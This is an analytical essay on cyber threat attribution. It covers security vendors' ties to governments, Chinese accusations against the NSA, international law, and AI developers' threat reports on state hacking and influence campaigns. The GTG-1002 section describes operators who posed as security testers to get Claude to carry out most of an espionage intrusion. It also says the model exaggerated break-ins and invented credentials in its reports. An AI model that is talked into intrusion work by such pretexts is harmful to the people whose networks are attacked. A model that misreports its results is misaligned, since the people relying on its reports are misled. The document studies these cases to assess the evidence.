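More simply, a vendor could publish its rule for naming states before it has a case to apply it to. Kaspersky's rule is crude but well known, so readers don't infer anything when its reports don't name a country. Unit 42 has published detailed standards for deciding when its analysts know who was responsible, but the standards don't cover cases where executives would rather not publish the answer.

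## How intelligence firms and state agencies depend on each other

Palo Alto Networks apparently left China out of a report because it feared the Chinese government. A firm's own government can also influence it, usually by helping it. The government buys the firm's products, passes on warnings, vouches for its findings and trains many of the people the firm later hires. Agencies do this because firms have things that agencies can't easily get for themselves.

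### What firms give governments

Most of the computers that foreign hackers break into belong to companies. Agencies in democracies generally can't search them without permission or a warrant, but security vendors already have software on them. In December 2020 FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, found that intruders had stolen its hacking tools, and traced the theft to a tampered update of network software made by SolarWinds. The same update had let Russian spies into about nine US federal agencies, and the government learned the scale of the operation from FireEye.

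Firms also supply evidence that officials can discuss in public. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) explains that a government accusing another state needs to show enough evidence to convince people it has the right culprit, but doing so may reveal how its spies found out. A company's report avoids this problem because it reveals only the company's own methods. Mandiant's report on Unit 61398, for example, identified a building in Pudong that journalists could look up. Three weeks after it was published, President Obama's national security adviser, Tom Donilon, publicly called on China to stop hackers from stealing business secrets.

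Derian-Toth and colleagues also examined public accusations from 2015 to early 2020. The US government and American companies made more of them than anyone else, and 75% were against China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Countries with strong security industries and close links between companies and government tended to be more successful at attribution. This pattern is hard to interpret because such countries also tend to be rich and have many allies. The data came from the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, which is in English and so may miss some accusations.

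### What governments give firms

Agencies also send information to firms. The main automatic channel in the United States is Automated Indicator Sharing, in which a government server sends indicators of compromise directly to participants' security equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), most of these indicators come from government agencies. Some originate in classified operations, although the indicators are not classified.

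This channel can make one source look like two. Suppose an agency intercepts hackers' messages, learns the address of a server they use, and puts the address into the feed without explanation. A vendor sees customers' machines contacting that server, investigates, and blames a state. Officials then cite the vendor. Everyone may have been honest, and the vendor has added real evidence about the victims. But the vendor investigated that server only because the agency listed it, so its report is weaker confirmation than it seems.

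Governments also invest in firms. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that the CIA launched in 1999, buys stakes in companies whose technology might help American intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel (2009) announced an investment in FireEye and an agreement to develop its technology, without disclosing the terms or which agencies were interested. In the same year, In-Q-Tel and Google's venture fund each put less than $10 million into Recorded Future, according to Adweek's *Google, CIA Back a Startup that Predicts the Future*.

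Both firms have since changed hands. FireEye went public in 2013 and later split up, and Google bought Mandiant. Mastercard bought Recorded Future in 2024. In-Q-Tel presumably gave up its stakes long ago, but the association with the CIA lasted. Years after In-Q-Tel invested, CyberScoop ran the headline *CIA-backed Recorded Future gets new $25 million investment*.

FireEye took investment from an intelligence agency, but that didn't make its findings wrong. It blamed Russian hackers for the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde, which suited Washington, but French judicial sources separately confirmed the link. An intelligence agency's money seems more likely to affect which hackers a firm studies than what it concludes about them.

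Firms also benefit from security clearances, because cleared staff can hear secrets that explain what the firm is seeing. Britain has organised this through Industry 100, a scheme that brings company staff to work part-time at the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC had 160 of these secondees by October 2025, a record. They work there between one day a week and one day a month, and all need security clearance. Their work has included a system for sharing threat data between government and industry.

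Companies that second staff to the NCSC keep paying them, which the NCSC says is meant to maintain independence. This keeps the secondees off the government's payroll, but they still answer to employers that may sell to the government or compete with other participating companies. The NCSC reports that the teams hosting the secondees rated over 80% of them at least "valuable".

Staff also move permanently between agencies and firms. Shawn Henry left a senior post at the FBI in 2012 to join CrowdStrike, four years before the firm investigated the break-in at the Democratic National Committee. Former officials know how agencies work and whom to call, but their presence also gives accused states an easy way to dismiss a firm's findings. Firms also gain credibility from official praise, such as when the Justice Department thanks Microsoft or Mandiant for helping with an indictment.

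### American cooperation since 2025

The best-known American partnership is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched in 2021. PubK's *CISA Launches New Public-Private Defense Collaborative* lists CrowdStrike, FireEye Mandiant, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Palo Alto Networks among its first partners, along with telecoms companies. Members exchange information about current attacks, plan for future ones and write joint warnings. CISA's *JCDC FAQs* calls the arrangement a "co-equal partnership".

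The Collaborative depended heavily on contractors, who wrote the memos and arranged the meetings. Their contract expired in July 2025, while the homeland security secretary was insisting that her office approve nearly every contract in the department. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the number of contractors fell from more than 100 to 10 within days. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its work but would not describe them.

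CISA has lost about a third of its workforce. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reports that President Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, to run the agency. Palantir sells data analysis software to the American military and intelligence agencies, and In-Q-Tel was an early investor.

In March 2025 the government also abolished the council through which operators of power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure had privately discussed threats with officials for nearly two decades. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, did not appear until 1 July 2026. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, notes that the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its working group's findings in the meantime because the legal protections were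 gone. Industries used to choose their own representatives, but CISA's director now has the final say over who takes part. If the Senate confirms LoSapio, a former Palantir executive will hold that power.

Much of the remaining cooperation depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency. The law lets a company pass threat information to the government or to a competitor without being sued for it or breaking competition rules. The information is exempt from public records requests. Sharing is voluntary, and companies must remove personal details first.

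Congress let the law expire at the end of September 2025. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the law lapsed for six weeks that autumn and for a shorter period at the end of January 2026. The latest short extension runs out on 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House's version of the yearly defence bill would renew the law for ten years and the Senate's would not. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants any long renewal to ban officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January.

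It isn't clear how much harm the uncertainty has done. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the law the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse". In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change", though he thought some newcomers might have held back. Daniel's view probably deserves more weight because he could judge from what happened during the gaps. But the gaps were short, and his members had already agreed to share. The oil and gas industry's reaction to losing a different set of protections suggests that some companies would stop sharing if the law lapsed for good.

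Daniel also wants Congress to update the law for AI. He thinks its definitions arguably cover much of what is needed, but he would like them to include distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs without permission. American agencies issued an advisory on these attacks in September 2026. The Congressional Research Service raises the bigger option of requiring companies that collect large amounts of threat data, such as security firms and cloud providers, to share it.

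### Researchers as intelligence brokers

In *The ethics and perils of APT research*, Guerrero-Saade (2016), then at Kaspersky, argued that firms had drifted into this relationship without much preparation. In his view, researchers who study state hacking had become intelligence brokers who obtain secrets, interpret them and decide who receives them, as an intelligence agency does. Unlike an agency's staff, however, they have no recognised reason to do this work, no legal protection and no government to absorb the political consequences. He compares such research to following FBI detectives during a surveillance operation, warning the people they were watching, and then selling the story under a company's brand.

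He compares agencies and firms at each stage of the work. An agency begins with a customer's question, which tells it what is relevant and when to stop. A researcher at a firm often begins with a strange file from a hacked computer. Firms mostly hire computer scientists, so their political analysis tends to be weak. They present guesses as facts and treat a country as one person with one motive. Before sharing a secret, an agency considers what might happen if that customer learned it. Firms tend to leave that decision to sales and public relations staff, who can count sales but have no way to measure the harm a sale does.

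Delivering the findings causes the most trouble. A firm may tell the original victim, then other likely victims, and finally the public. The agency behind the hacking sees these disclosures as a series of hostile acts. It loses its access, then its other targets become suspicious, and then it is publicly embarrassed. Guerrero-Saade thinks the agency will find it unforgivable if the reports also reveal which part of its government wanted the information.

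Agencies can respond in many ways, and he thinks murder is among the less likely because it rarely solves the problem. They can appeal to a researcher's patriotism, blackmail them over debts or secrets, or cancel a foreigner's residence permit. They can threaten a firm's government contracts or spread rumours that lose it customers. They can also hack the firm and read what it knows about everyone else's operations. In June 2015, Kaspersky disclosed a break-in by hackers who were interested in its research on espionage.

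He proposed giving one person, a strategist, authority over what the firm releases, even when this loses sales. The strategist would maintain private contacts with intelligence services and sometimes withhold findings from a paying customer who couldn't use them safely. He expected public reports to disappear as a result, leaving buyers with no outside experts to tell them whether a threat was real, so he suggested three ways to check. An outside body could certify trustworthy vendors. A university team could receive only the original files and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Or vendors could deposit scrambled versions of their findings with a third party, which could measure the overlap without reading them.

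Vendors kept publishing, probably because publicity still sells subscriptions. But Guerrero-Saade was right about the danger, and China's ban on American and Israeli software further supports his warning that the industry was splitting along national lines. His remedy is harder to accept. If Reuters' sources are right, Palo Alto Networks' executives did roughly what he recommends when they weighed the risks to staff and clients and released less than the analysts knew. That may have been good for the company, but it left readers worse informed. A firm that stays quiet about an agency's operations to keep on good terms with it is no longer an independent source on that agency.

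### Pressure on firms

Guerrero-Saade had moved to SentinelOne by April 2025, when the American government put the company under pressure over Chris Krebs, its chief intelligence and public policy officer. Krebs had been CISA's first director until Trump dismissed him in November 2020 for vouching for the security of the election Trump had just lost. In a memorandum of 9 April 2025, Trump told officials to revoke Krebs's security clearance, investigate his time in government, and suspend clearances held at organisations associated with him, naming SentinelOne.

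The direct damage was small. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later to fight the order on his own. The reaction of other companies was more worrying. Reuters asked more than 30 large cybersecurity firms and industry groups for comment, and only Daniel's Cyber Threat Alliance was willing to criticise the order.

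Trump was punishing Krebs for remarks about an American election, not for attribution, and SentinelOne has continued to accuse China. But many government contracts require cleared staff, so any firm whose findings embarrass the White House now has to consider that its staff could lose their clearances too. CISA was also under pressure from the White House, which accused it of having suppressed conservative views. A day after the memorandum, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported plans to remove about 1,300 people from the agency.

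Recorded Future, which owns the news site that published their story, had faced a different sort of pressure four months earlier, in December 2024, when Russia's prosecutor general declared it "undesirable". He accused the company of working with the CIA, collecting data on Russian forces and giving Ukrainians free access to its software. The CIA accusation was an obvious one to make because In-Q-Tel, a venture fund backed by the agency, had invested in the company. Christopher Ahlberg, its chief executive, called the designation a rare compliment.

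The company presumably had little business left in Russia to lose. The law is more dangerous for Russians, who can be fined for taking part in an undesirable organisation's work and imprisoned if they do it again. Informants and freelance researchers in Moscow now have good reason to avoid contact with the company.

Russia treats its own researchers far more harshly. It arrested Ruslan Stoyanov, who ran Kaspersky's investigations of computer crime, in December 2016, and a military court sentenced him to 14 years for treason after a closed trial. He had worked closely with the cyber unit of the Federal Security Service (FSB), whose deputy head received 22 years in the same case. Because the trial was closed, outsiders cannot judge whether either man was guilty, but other Russian researchers could see the risk of acting as a go-between.

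Kaspersky has also lost most of its American business. The US government removed its software from federal computers in 2017, and the Commerce Department banned new sales to Americans in 2024. Officials argued that Russia could force the company to help its spies, but published little evidence that this had happened. The worry was reasonable because the software has deep access to customers' machines, and Chinese officials have much the same worry about American vendors.

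### China's accusations against the United States

China also has partnerships with companies, but gives them less choice. Since September 2021, firms that supply network products there have had to report any security flaw in those products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Accusations against American agencies often come from 360 Security Technology, also known as Qihoo 360, working with the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state body in Tianjin. State media then publicise the accusations.

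In March 2020, 360 accused the CIA of spending 11 years hacking Chinese airlines, research institutes, oil companies and government agencies. The malware matched tools described in Vault 7, a collection of CIA files that WikiLeaks published in 2017. 360 said it had caught some of the tools in use before the leak. Without that evidence the match would prove little, because anybody could have copied the designs once they were public.

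Part of 360's claim had good outside support. In April 2017 the American vendor Symantec had compared the Vault 7 leak with malware it was already tracking. New features had appeared in the malware on, or within days of, the dates in a leaked change log for a CIA tool. Symantec linked the group using the malware to 40 targets in 16 countries but did not name the CIA. Two firms from rival countries had therefore made the same match from their own collections, although both needed the same leak to interpret it. 360 mainly added a list of Chinese victims, which nobody outside China could check. Two months after 360's report, the US government put the firm on a trade blacklist, citing the risk that it would help buy goods for the Chinese military.

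The strongest Chinese case came from Pangu Lab, a Beijing research company, in February 2022. It described a hidden program called Bvp47, found in a Chinese government department's systems in 2013, that would obey only someone with a particular secret digital key. That key was in files stolen from the Equation Group, which is widely thought to be part of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and published in 2016 and 2017 by an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers. A forger could have built such a program only after the leak, but someone had uploaded a copy to the public malware library VirusTotal in late 2013, so readers need not rely on Pangu for the date. The evidence is about as good as anything that Western vendors have published. But Pangu waited years to release it, which suggests that somebody chose the moment for political reasons.

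Later accusations were harder to test. In September 2022 the virus centre and 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They said the intruders had used 41 tools, worked American office hours, taken American holidays off and used English-language systems. Such clues are easy to fake. They also said that an operator's mistake had revealed a folder name on the attackers' own system, and that some tools matched those in the Shadow Brokers' files. The mistake would be good evidence if outsiders could see the logs. The matches had lost much of their value as evidence because the tools had been public for five years.

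The virus centre was least convincing about Volt Typhoon, the hackers whom Microsoft and Western governments accused in 2023 of breaking into American infrastructure on China's behalf. In three reports in 2024, it claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang. It also claimed that American agencies had exaggerated the threat to protect their budgets and surveillance powers, and that vendors had gone along in the hope of contracts. Trellix and ThreatMon, two security firms whose research it cited, said it had misrepresented their work. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the hacking at a private meeting with American diplomats in December 2024, though their remarks were ambiguous.

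In *China's Cyber Revenge* (2024), Dakota Cary, a China specialist at SentinelOne, found that the Chinese accusers in this campaign mostly reused leaked American documents and rarely published technical evidence from victims' machines. He also found that from 2023 some accusations appeared only in state media. Cary's employer competes with the Chinese firms and is based in a country that accuses China of hacking, but anyone can check his main point in the reports.

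His conclusion may need some updating. In October 2025, when China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps the country's official time, China's national computer emergency team also published a technical analysis. It described three implants and compared one with DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit leaked by the Shadow Brokers. The comparison still depended on a leak, but it gave foreign analysts something specific to examine.

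America certainly hacks China. Files that Edward Snowden took from the NSA showed that the agency had broken into the servers of the telecoms company Huawei. Western readers who reject every Chinese report because of who published it will sometimes reject accurate ones. A report's evidence is a better guide to its accuracy than its publisher's nationality. Pangu's evidence is strong, while the virus centre's evidence for its account of Volt Typhoon is poor.

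### What a private accusation counts for in law

A company's attribution has no legal force between states. The usual starting point for deciding whether a state is legally responsible is the draft articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. States accept much of their content as binding custom. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Whatever an army unit does in its official role is attributable to the state. A private group's act is attributable mainly if the group was following the state's instructions or was under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the act as its own.

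The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In 1986 it held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and supplied, because it did not have effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, a vendor can be right to call hackers "state-sponsored" even when the state is not legally responsible for a particular break-in. For example, i-SOON broke into some targets without orders and then offered the data to police bureaus. It would be much easier to hold China responsible for break-ins by Unit 61398, whose members are soldiers.

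Even when an attribution is certain, it may not show that anyone broke international law. States disagree about whether spying on another country's computers breaches any obligation, and Derian-Toth and colleagues call this a grey area.

A vendor's report can serve as evidence, and a government may adopt its conclusion, but the accusation is then the government's own. Governments, unlike companies, can also respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would be illegal if the other state had not broken the law first. A government that does so takes the risk that its accusation is wrong.

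In a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice said it would be cautious about material prepared specially for the case or coming from a single source. It preferred evidence recorded at the time by people with direct knowledge. A vendor's original logs would probably count for more than its published report, and a second report based on the first might count for very little.

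No treaty requires a state to publish its evidence before accusing another of hacking. Brian Egan, the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that there was no such obligation, and Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, took the same view in 2018. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that accusations "should be substantiated". But their report is not binding, and they did not say how much evidence was enough or who should see it. Before taking countermeasures, a state normally has to offer to negotiate and ask the accused to stop, but it does not have to show its proof. Sanctioning a country's companies and expelling its diplomats are usually lawful anyway, so most governments that accuse others of hacking never have to prove their case to an international court.

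The legal scholar Eichensehr has argued that states should create a legal duty to publish enough evidence for others to check an accusation. Some scholars want an international body to do the checking. Governments object that such a duty would expose their sources. This objection is serious when the only evidence is an intercepted message, but much weaker when a vendor has already published logs and malware that point to the same culprit.

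## AI developers as intelligence producers

A security vendor can publish malware and server logs because it collects them from machines that hackers have broken into. An AI developer's best evidence is what its customers type into its model and what the model does in response. The developer can't easily publish this evidence, since the conversations may contain stolen data or instructions that others could copy. So Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sometimes know things about an operation that no vendor could find out, but have trouble proving them.

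### What the developer sees

People normally need an account to use a commercial model. To open one, they usually have to provide an email address, a phone number and a payment method, and each login records their IP address. The developer already has these records, which prosecutors would have to obtain through a legal demand.

Hackers and propagandists disguise their accounts. Anthropic blocks access to its model, Claude, from Iran, so the Iranian propagandists it described in September 2026 used VPNs and foreign phone numbers. But according to Anthropic, they repeatedly mentioned in their conversations with Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what they did there.

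Prompts, the requests that users send to a model, can also show what an operation is for. A vendor that finds intruders in a ministry's network has to infer what they wanted, while a developer may be able to read the target list in the prompts. A developer may also learn of an operation earlier. Social media companies tend to notice an influence campaign once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic can sometimes see one while people are still planning it.

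When a model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results by itself, the developer's servers process every step. The developer can therefore see how much of an attack its model carried out. Security vendors have to infer this from the traces an attack leaves. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity judged with high confidence that a hacking group with suspected links to China was using language models. It based this on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on decisions that made no sense, according to the technology news site The Stack.

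Evidence from accounts can even identify individuals, which vendors find very hard to do. Anthropic's September report describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, GTG-10007, who probably live in Changsha. Two were undergraduates at a university in the same province. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this, but a student who uses a chatbot for hacking may well also use it for job applications.

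The same evidence was much less clear about whether a state was involved. Anthropic called the operation espionage, and the group ran software that gathered foreign military documents of the kind a government would want. But the operators did their hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, and Anthropic did not say that any government had directed them.

### What the developer misses

Account records can point to the wrong person. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a model, and the key's owner is charged for that use. One French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. An analyst who looked only at the payment details would have blamed one of the keys' owners.

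A developer also cannot see what hackers do with somebody else's model. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes an operation by Vapor Panda, a group that CrowdStrike links to China. Its AI agents attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October 2026. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and partly on a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. An American developer would have seen, at most, the activity that ran on the second model. DeepSeek is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run a private copy, and it is possible that no developer had logs of the rest.

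CrowdStrike also investigated the operation, confirming break-ins at nine organisations and recovering transcripts in which an operator instructed the agents in Chinese. Kaspersky reported a separate campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers ran the language model on their own server, where apparently no developer could monitor its use. Kaspersky tied the campaign to Chinese speakers through comments in the code, a Chinese online service and the hours at which the attackers restarted their server, but did not link it to any known group.

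An AI developer's reports describe only the hackers who used its model. The most careful state agencies are probably the most likely to avoid a foreign company's servers, so their absence from the reports is weak evidence of how much they use AI.

Developers also often cannot tell what happened to the victims. They see the commands their model sent and the responses that came back through it, but not what the hackers later did with the stolen data. Anthropic says it loses sight of influence campaigns once they go live. After that, it relies on public sources and other companies.

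### The GTG-1002 report

The best-known finding of this kind is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). In mid-September, Anthropic noticed what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. It named the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people who misuse AI. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, but Anthropic could confirm only a handful of successful break-ins. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banned the accounts, and notified the authorities and some of the organisations affected.

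Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several a second, faster than people can work. Far more data went into the model than text came out, which suggested that Claude was sifting stolen files rather than explaining things to someone. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as whether to use a stolen password. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes checking its results.

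It isn't clear what the percentages measure. Measured by time, that example puts the human share between 2/242 and 10/70, or roughly 1% to 14%, but Anthropic put people's share of the total effort at 10 to 20 percent. It may have averaged over many tasks or counted something other than time. The estimate also covers only work that Anthropic could observe. Suppose the logs show 100 hours of work, 85 of them done by the model, and the hackers spent another 50 hours elsewhere building their software and studying what they had stolen. The model's share of the whole operation would then be:

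85 / (100 + 50) ≈ 57%

Even in the part of the operation it could see, Anthropic had to check each of Claude's claims, as the hackers did. Claude's reports to the hackers were often exaggerated and sometimes contained invented data, such as passwords that did not work, so a log in which it reports a break-in is weak evidence that one happened. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the logs. That was probably the only practical way to get through so much data, but it exposed the investigation to the same kind of error.

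The attribution to China is much harder to assess. In a shorter announcement, which The Stack quotes, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored. The full report leaves out those words and presents no evidence for the attribution. It describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and says there are signs that it passed its access to other teams, but those features would fit the intelligence services of several countries. Readers of Mandiant's 2013 report could look up the building in Pudong, but Anthropic's report names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise, so its readers had no way to check who was responsible.

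### The critics

The missing indicators drew the most complaints. Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them without this information. Government agencies in several countries had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign, which provided a clear standard for comparison. A security specialist who writes as djnn complained that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable".

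Anthropic replied that it could not disclose everything. It had good reason to withhold victims' names, and perhaps details that would teach hackers how it had caught them. It had less reason to withhold server addresses, because the hackers already knew they had been found when Anthropic banned their accounts weeks earlier. Indicators might have been less useful than usual, since the group relied mostly on freely available tools that legitimate testers also use, but a few addresses would still have let other companies search their old logs.

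Others doubted that the model could have done so much. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why attackers would get obedient, reliable work from models that frustrated everyone else. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the hackers "aren't inventing something new". The article also questioned the value of the automation, since so few attacks succeeded.

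The doubts about what models can do have not lasted. Within a year, CrowdStrike had found AI agents attacking hundreds of organisations and had the transcripts. These cases make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more believable, but they can't confirm its percentages or show whether the hackers worked for China.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic does benefit when people think its models are powerful and that AI needs rules. But LeCun was not neutral either, since Meta had released open-weight models of its own, and a report written purely as an advertisement would probably have left out the invented passwords. Anthropic's motive is still a reason to ask for evidence, and the report contained little.

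A researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Hackers presumably use whatever works best at the time, and by October 2026 Vapor Panda was mostly using DeepSeek.

### A Russian case with a second witness

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covered operations the company had disrupted since December 2025. The operator in it most similar to GTG-1002 is GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operator whose AI agents rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it.

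| | GTG-1002 (November 2025) | GTG-20006 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 30, described by industry | More than 20, described by type and region, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| Work done by the model | 80 to 90 percent | No figure; people mainly stepped in to adjust the automated workflows |
| Attribution | Chinese state-sponsored group | Russian espionage, consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard |
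| Stated confidence | High | None |
| Indicators | None | A section of indicators, and the names of seven hacking tools |
| Outside account cited | None | Microsoft's, from July 2026 |

The last row matters most. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published on 31 July, describes hackers who had been tampering with hotel Wi-Fi login pages since early May. Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-2945, a cluster it regards as part of Midnight Blizzard. Six weeks later, Anthropic described the same method in its account of GTG-20006 and pointed readers to Microsoft's report.

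The two companies had seen different parts of the operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Midnight Blizzard Targets Travelers via Captive Portals* reports that Microsoft was still investigating how the hackers had got control of the login pages, but had noticed that the affected networks shared equipment and management systems. Anthropic reported that the operator had compromised at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels. That would explain the shared systems, and Anthropic could not have copied it from what Microsoft had published. The companies may have exchanged information privately, since Anthropic shares its findings with industry partners, but their accounts still fit together much better than they would if one company had borrowed from the other.

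They support the attribution to a Russian agency less well, because Anthropic relied on public reporting for the link to Midnight Blizzard. CyberInsider's *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers* (2026) reports that Microsoft based that link on similarities to the group's earlier campaigns, including thefts of Microsoft 365 accounts. The American and British governments had attributed Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

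To conclude that the SVR ran GTG-20006, one has to accept that the operator Anthropic identified belongs to Storm-2945, that Storm-2945 belongs to Midnight Blizzard, and that Midnight Blizzard belongs to the SVR. If each claim were 90% certain and independent of the others, the chance that all three are true would be about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The case for Russia is stronger than that, because the operator could still be Russian if one of the claims were wrong. Microsoft noted that the campaign resembled one by Forest Blizzard, its name for the military intelligence group APT28, and confusing the two would have meant accusing the wrong Russian agency.

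Anthropic had therefore answered part of the criticism. The September report lists indicators for most of its hacking groups, the exception being GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group with the undergraduates. A ministry in Kyiv can therefore search its records for traces of GTG-20006. Malware that changes whenever someone detects it will quickly make some indicators obsolete, but old connections to the operator's servers stay in the logs.

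The criticism about attribution still applies. Anthropic gave no confidence level for GTG-20006. It also called GTG-1002 a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", though it had expressed high confidence in the attribution the year before. This may be loose wording, but if the company has changed its mind, it should explain why.

Readers also have only Anthropic's word that, apart from one case of model copying, none of the misuse involved its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits the safeguards on Mythos, and it may be right, but it may also have failed to detect misuse of its newest models.

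### Influence campaigns

Influence campaigns leave more for outsiders to examine because they aim to put material in front of people. Anthropic's September report describes nine campaigns and attributes four of them to states or state bodies.

| Campaign | Who Anthropic named | Evidence from the accounts | Evidence in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and online news in the Central African Republic | Politology, a Wagner influence branch that analysts think the SVR took over in 2023 | Scripts, staff contracts and forged official papers prepared by a Russian speaker | Broadcasts, and an investigation by the research project All Eyes On Wagner |
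| Articles for Russian state media | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT (high confidence) | Drafts that match published items | Archived posts, one of them identical to Claude's text |
| Iranian "cognitive warfare" | Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Users named their employers; documents carried official branding | Officials' jobs, and posts on Iranian channels |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (high confidence) | A file of standing instructions that named senior officials as recipients | Near-identical posts on X on 4 June 2026 |

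Public evidence usually confirms that the material appeared, but not who produced it. Anyone can check that Sputnik Africa's account posted a particular text, but only Anthropic can see that somebody had Claude write it beforehand, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic about who that user was.

Sources that seem to corroborate each other may also share an origin. Anthropic began investigating the Central African case after a tip from All Eyes On Wagner, which then confirmed the identities of the people involved. That confirmation is valuable, but the two did not discover the operation independently. Anthropic also found a Kenyan campaign through a tip from OpenAI, though it did not attribute that campaign to any government.

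User accounts also contain lies. The GTG-1002 hackers pretended to be security testers, and a forger could as easily write in Farsi and claim to work for an Iranian ministry. Contractors exaggerate too. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had dashboards showing millions of views, which Anthropic said it could not verify. In the Emirati case, a file that names senior officials as recipients shows whom its writer wanted to impress or serve, but doesn't quite show that those officials ordered the work. Anthropic presumably had more evidence, since it claimed high confidence and reported that the user also paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts. But it did not publish enough for anyone else to reach the same confidence.

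The Emirati case is still a useful addition to the public record, because vendors rarely blame America's partners for attacks on activists. In the study by Maschmeyer and colleagues, the Emirates appeared only in reports by independent researchers. An AI developer can notice a campaign when the attacker uses its service, even if none of the victims are paying customers. Developers' reports might therefore correct some of the bias in vendors' reports, although Anthropic blamed none of the nine campaigns on a Western government.

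Anthropic also limited its claims to what its evidence supported. It traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and saw signs that the agency's clients had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. It said it could not confirm who the clients were and had found no evidence that a government was directing the operation.

How much outsiders can check also depends on the evidence a campaign leaves behind. Suppose a developer reported that a foreign government ran a front research centre abroad and published articles under the names of invented journalists. Reporters could interview the centre's staff, ask who paid them, and ask editors whether they had met their contributors. This might show that the centre was a front and the journalists were invented, but it would be less likely to reveal which government was responsible. On that point, the public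 would depend largely on the developer's interpretation of its user accounts.

### Google's unnamed hackers

Google can combine evidence from Gemini's users with evidence from the victims who call in Mandiant. Its threat report of 16 November 2026 describes an AI system, "exploit_agent", that turned newly released security fixes into attacks without human supervision. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed on the internet. The system used several companies' models and some that ran locally, so no single developer could have seen the whole operation in its logs.

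Otto reports that Google said only that the hackers spoke Russian, which it inferred from Russian comments in the code. Data on the attackers' server showed an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Either criminals or spies could have that interest, so it was sensible for Google to say no more. Google named no group or state even though it had files from the attackers' own server, whereas a year earlier Anthropic had named China without publishing any evidence.

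Files on an exposed server are easier for others to check than a developer's private logs. Any researcher who scanned the internet at the right time could have copied them, though the hackers have probably taken the server down since.

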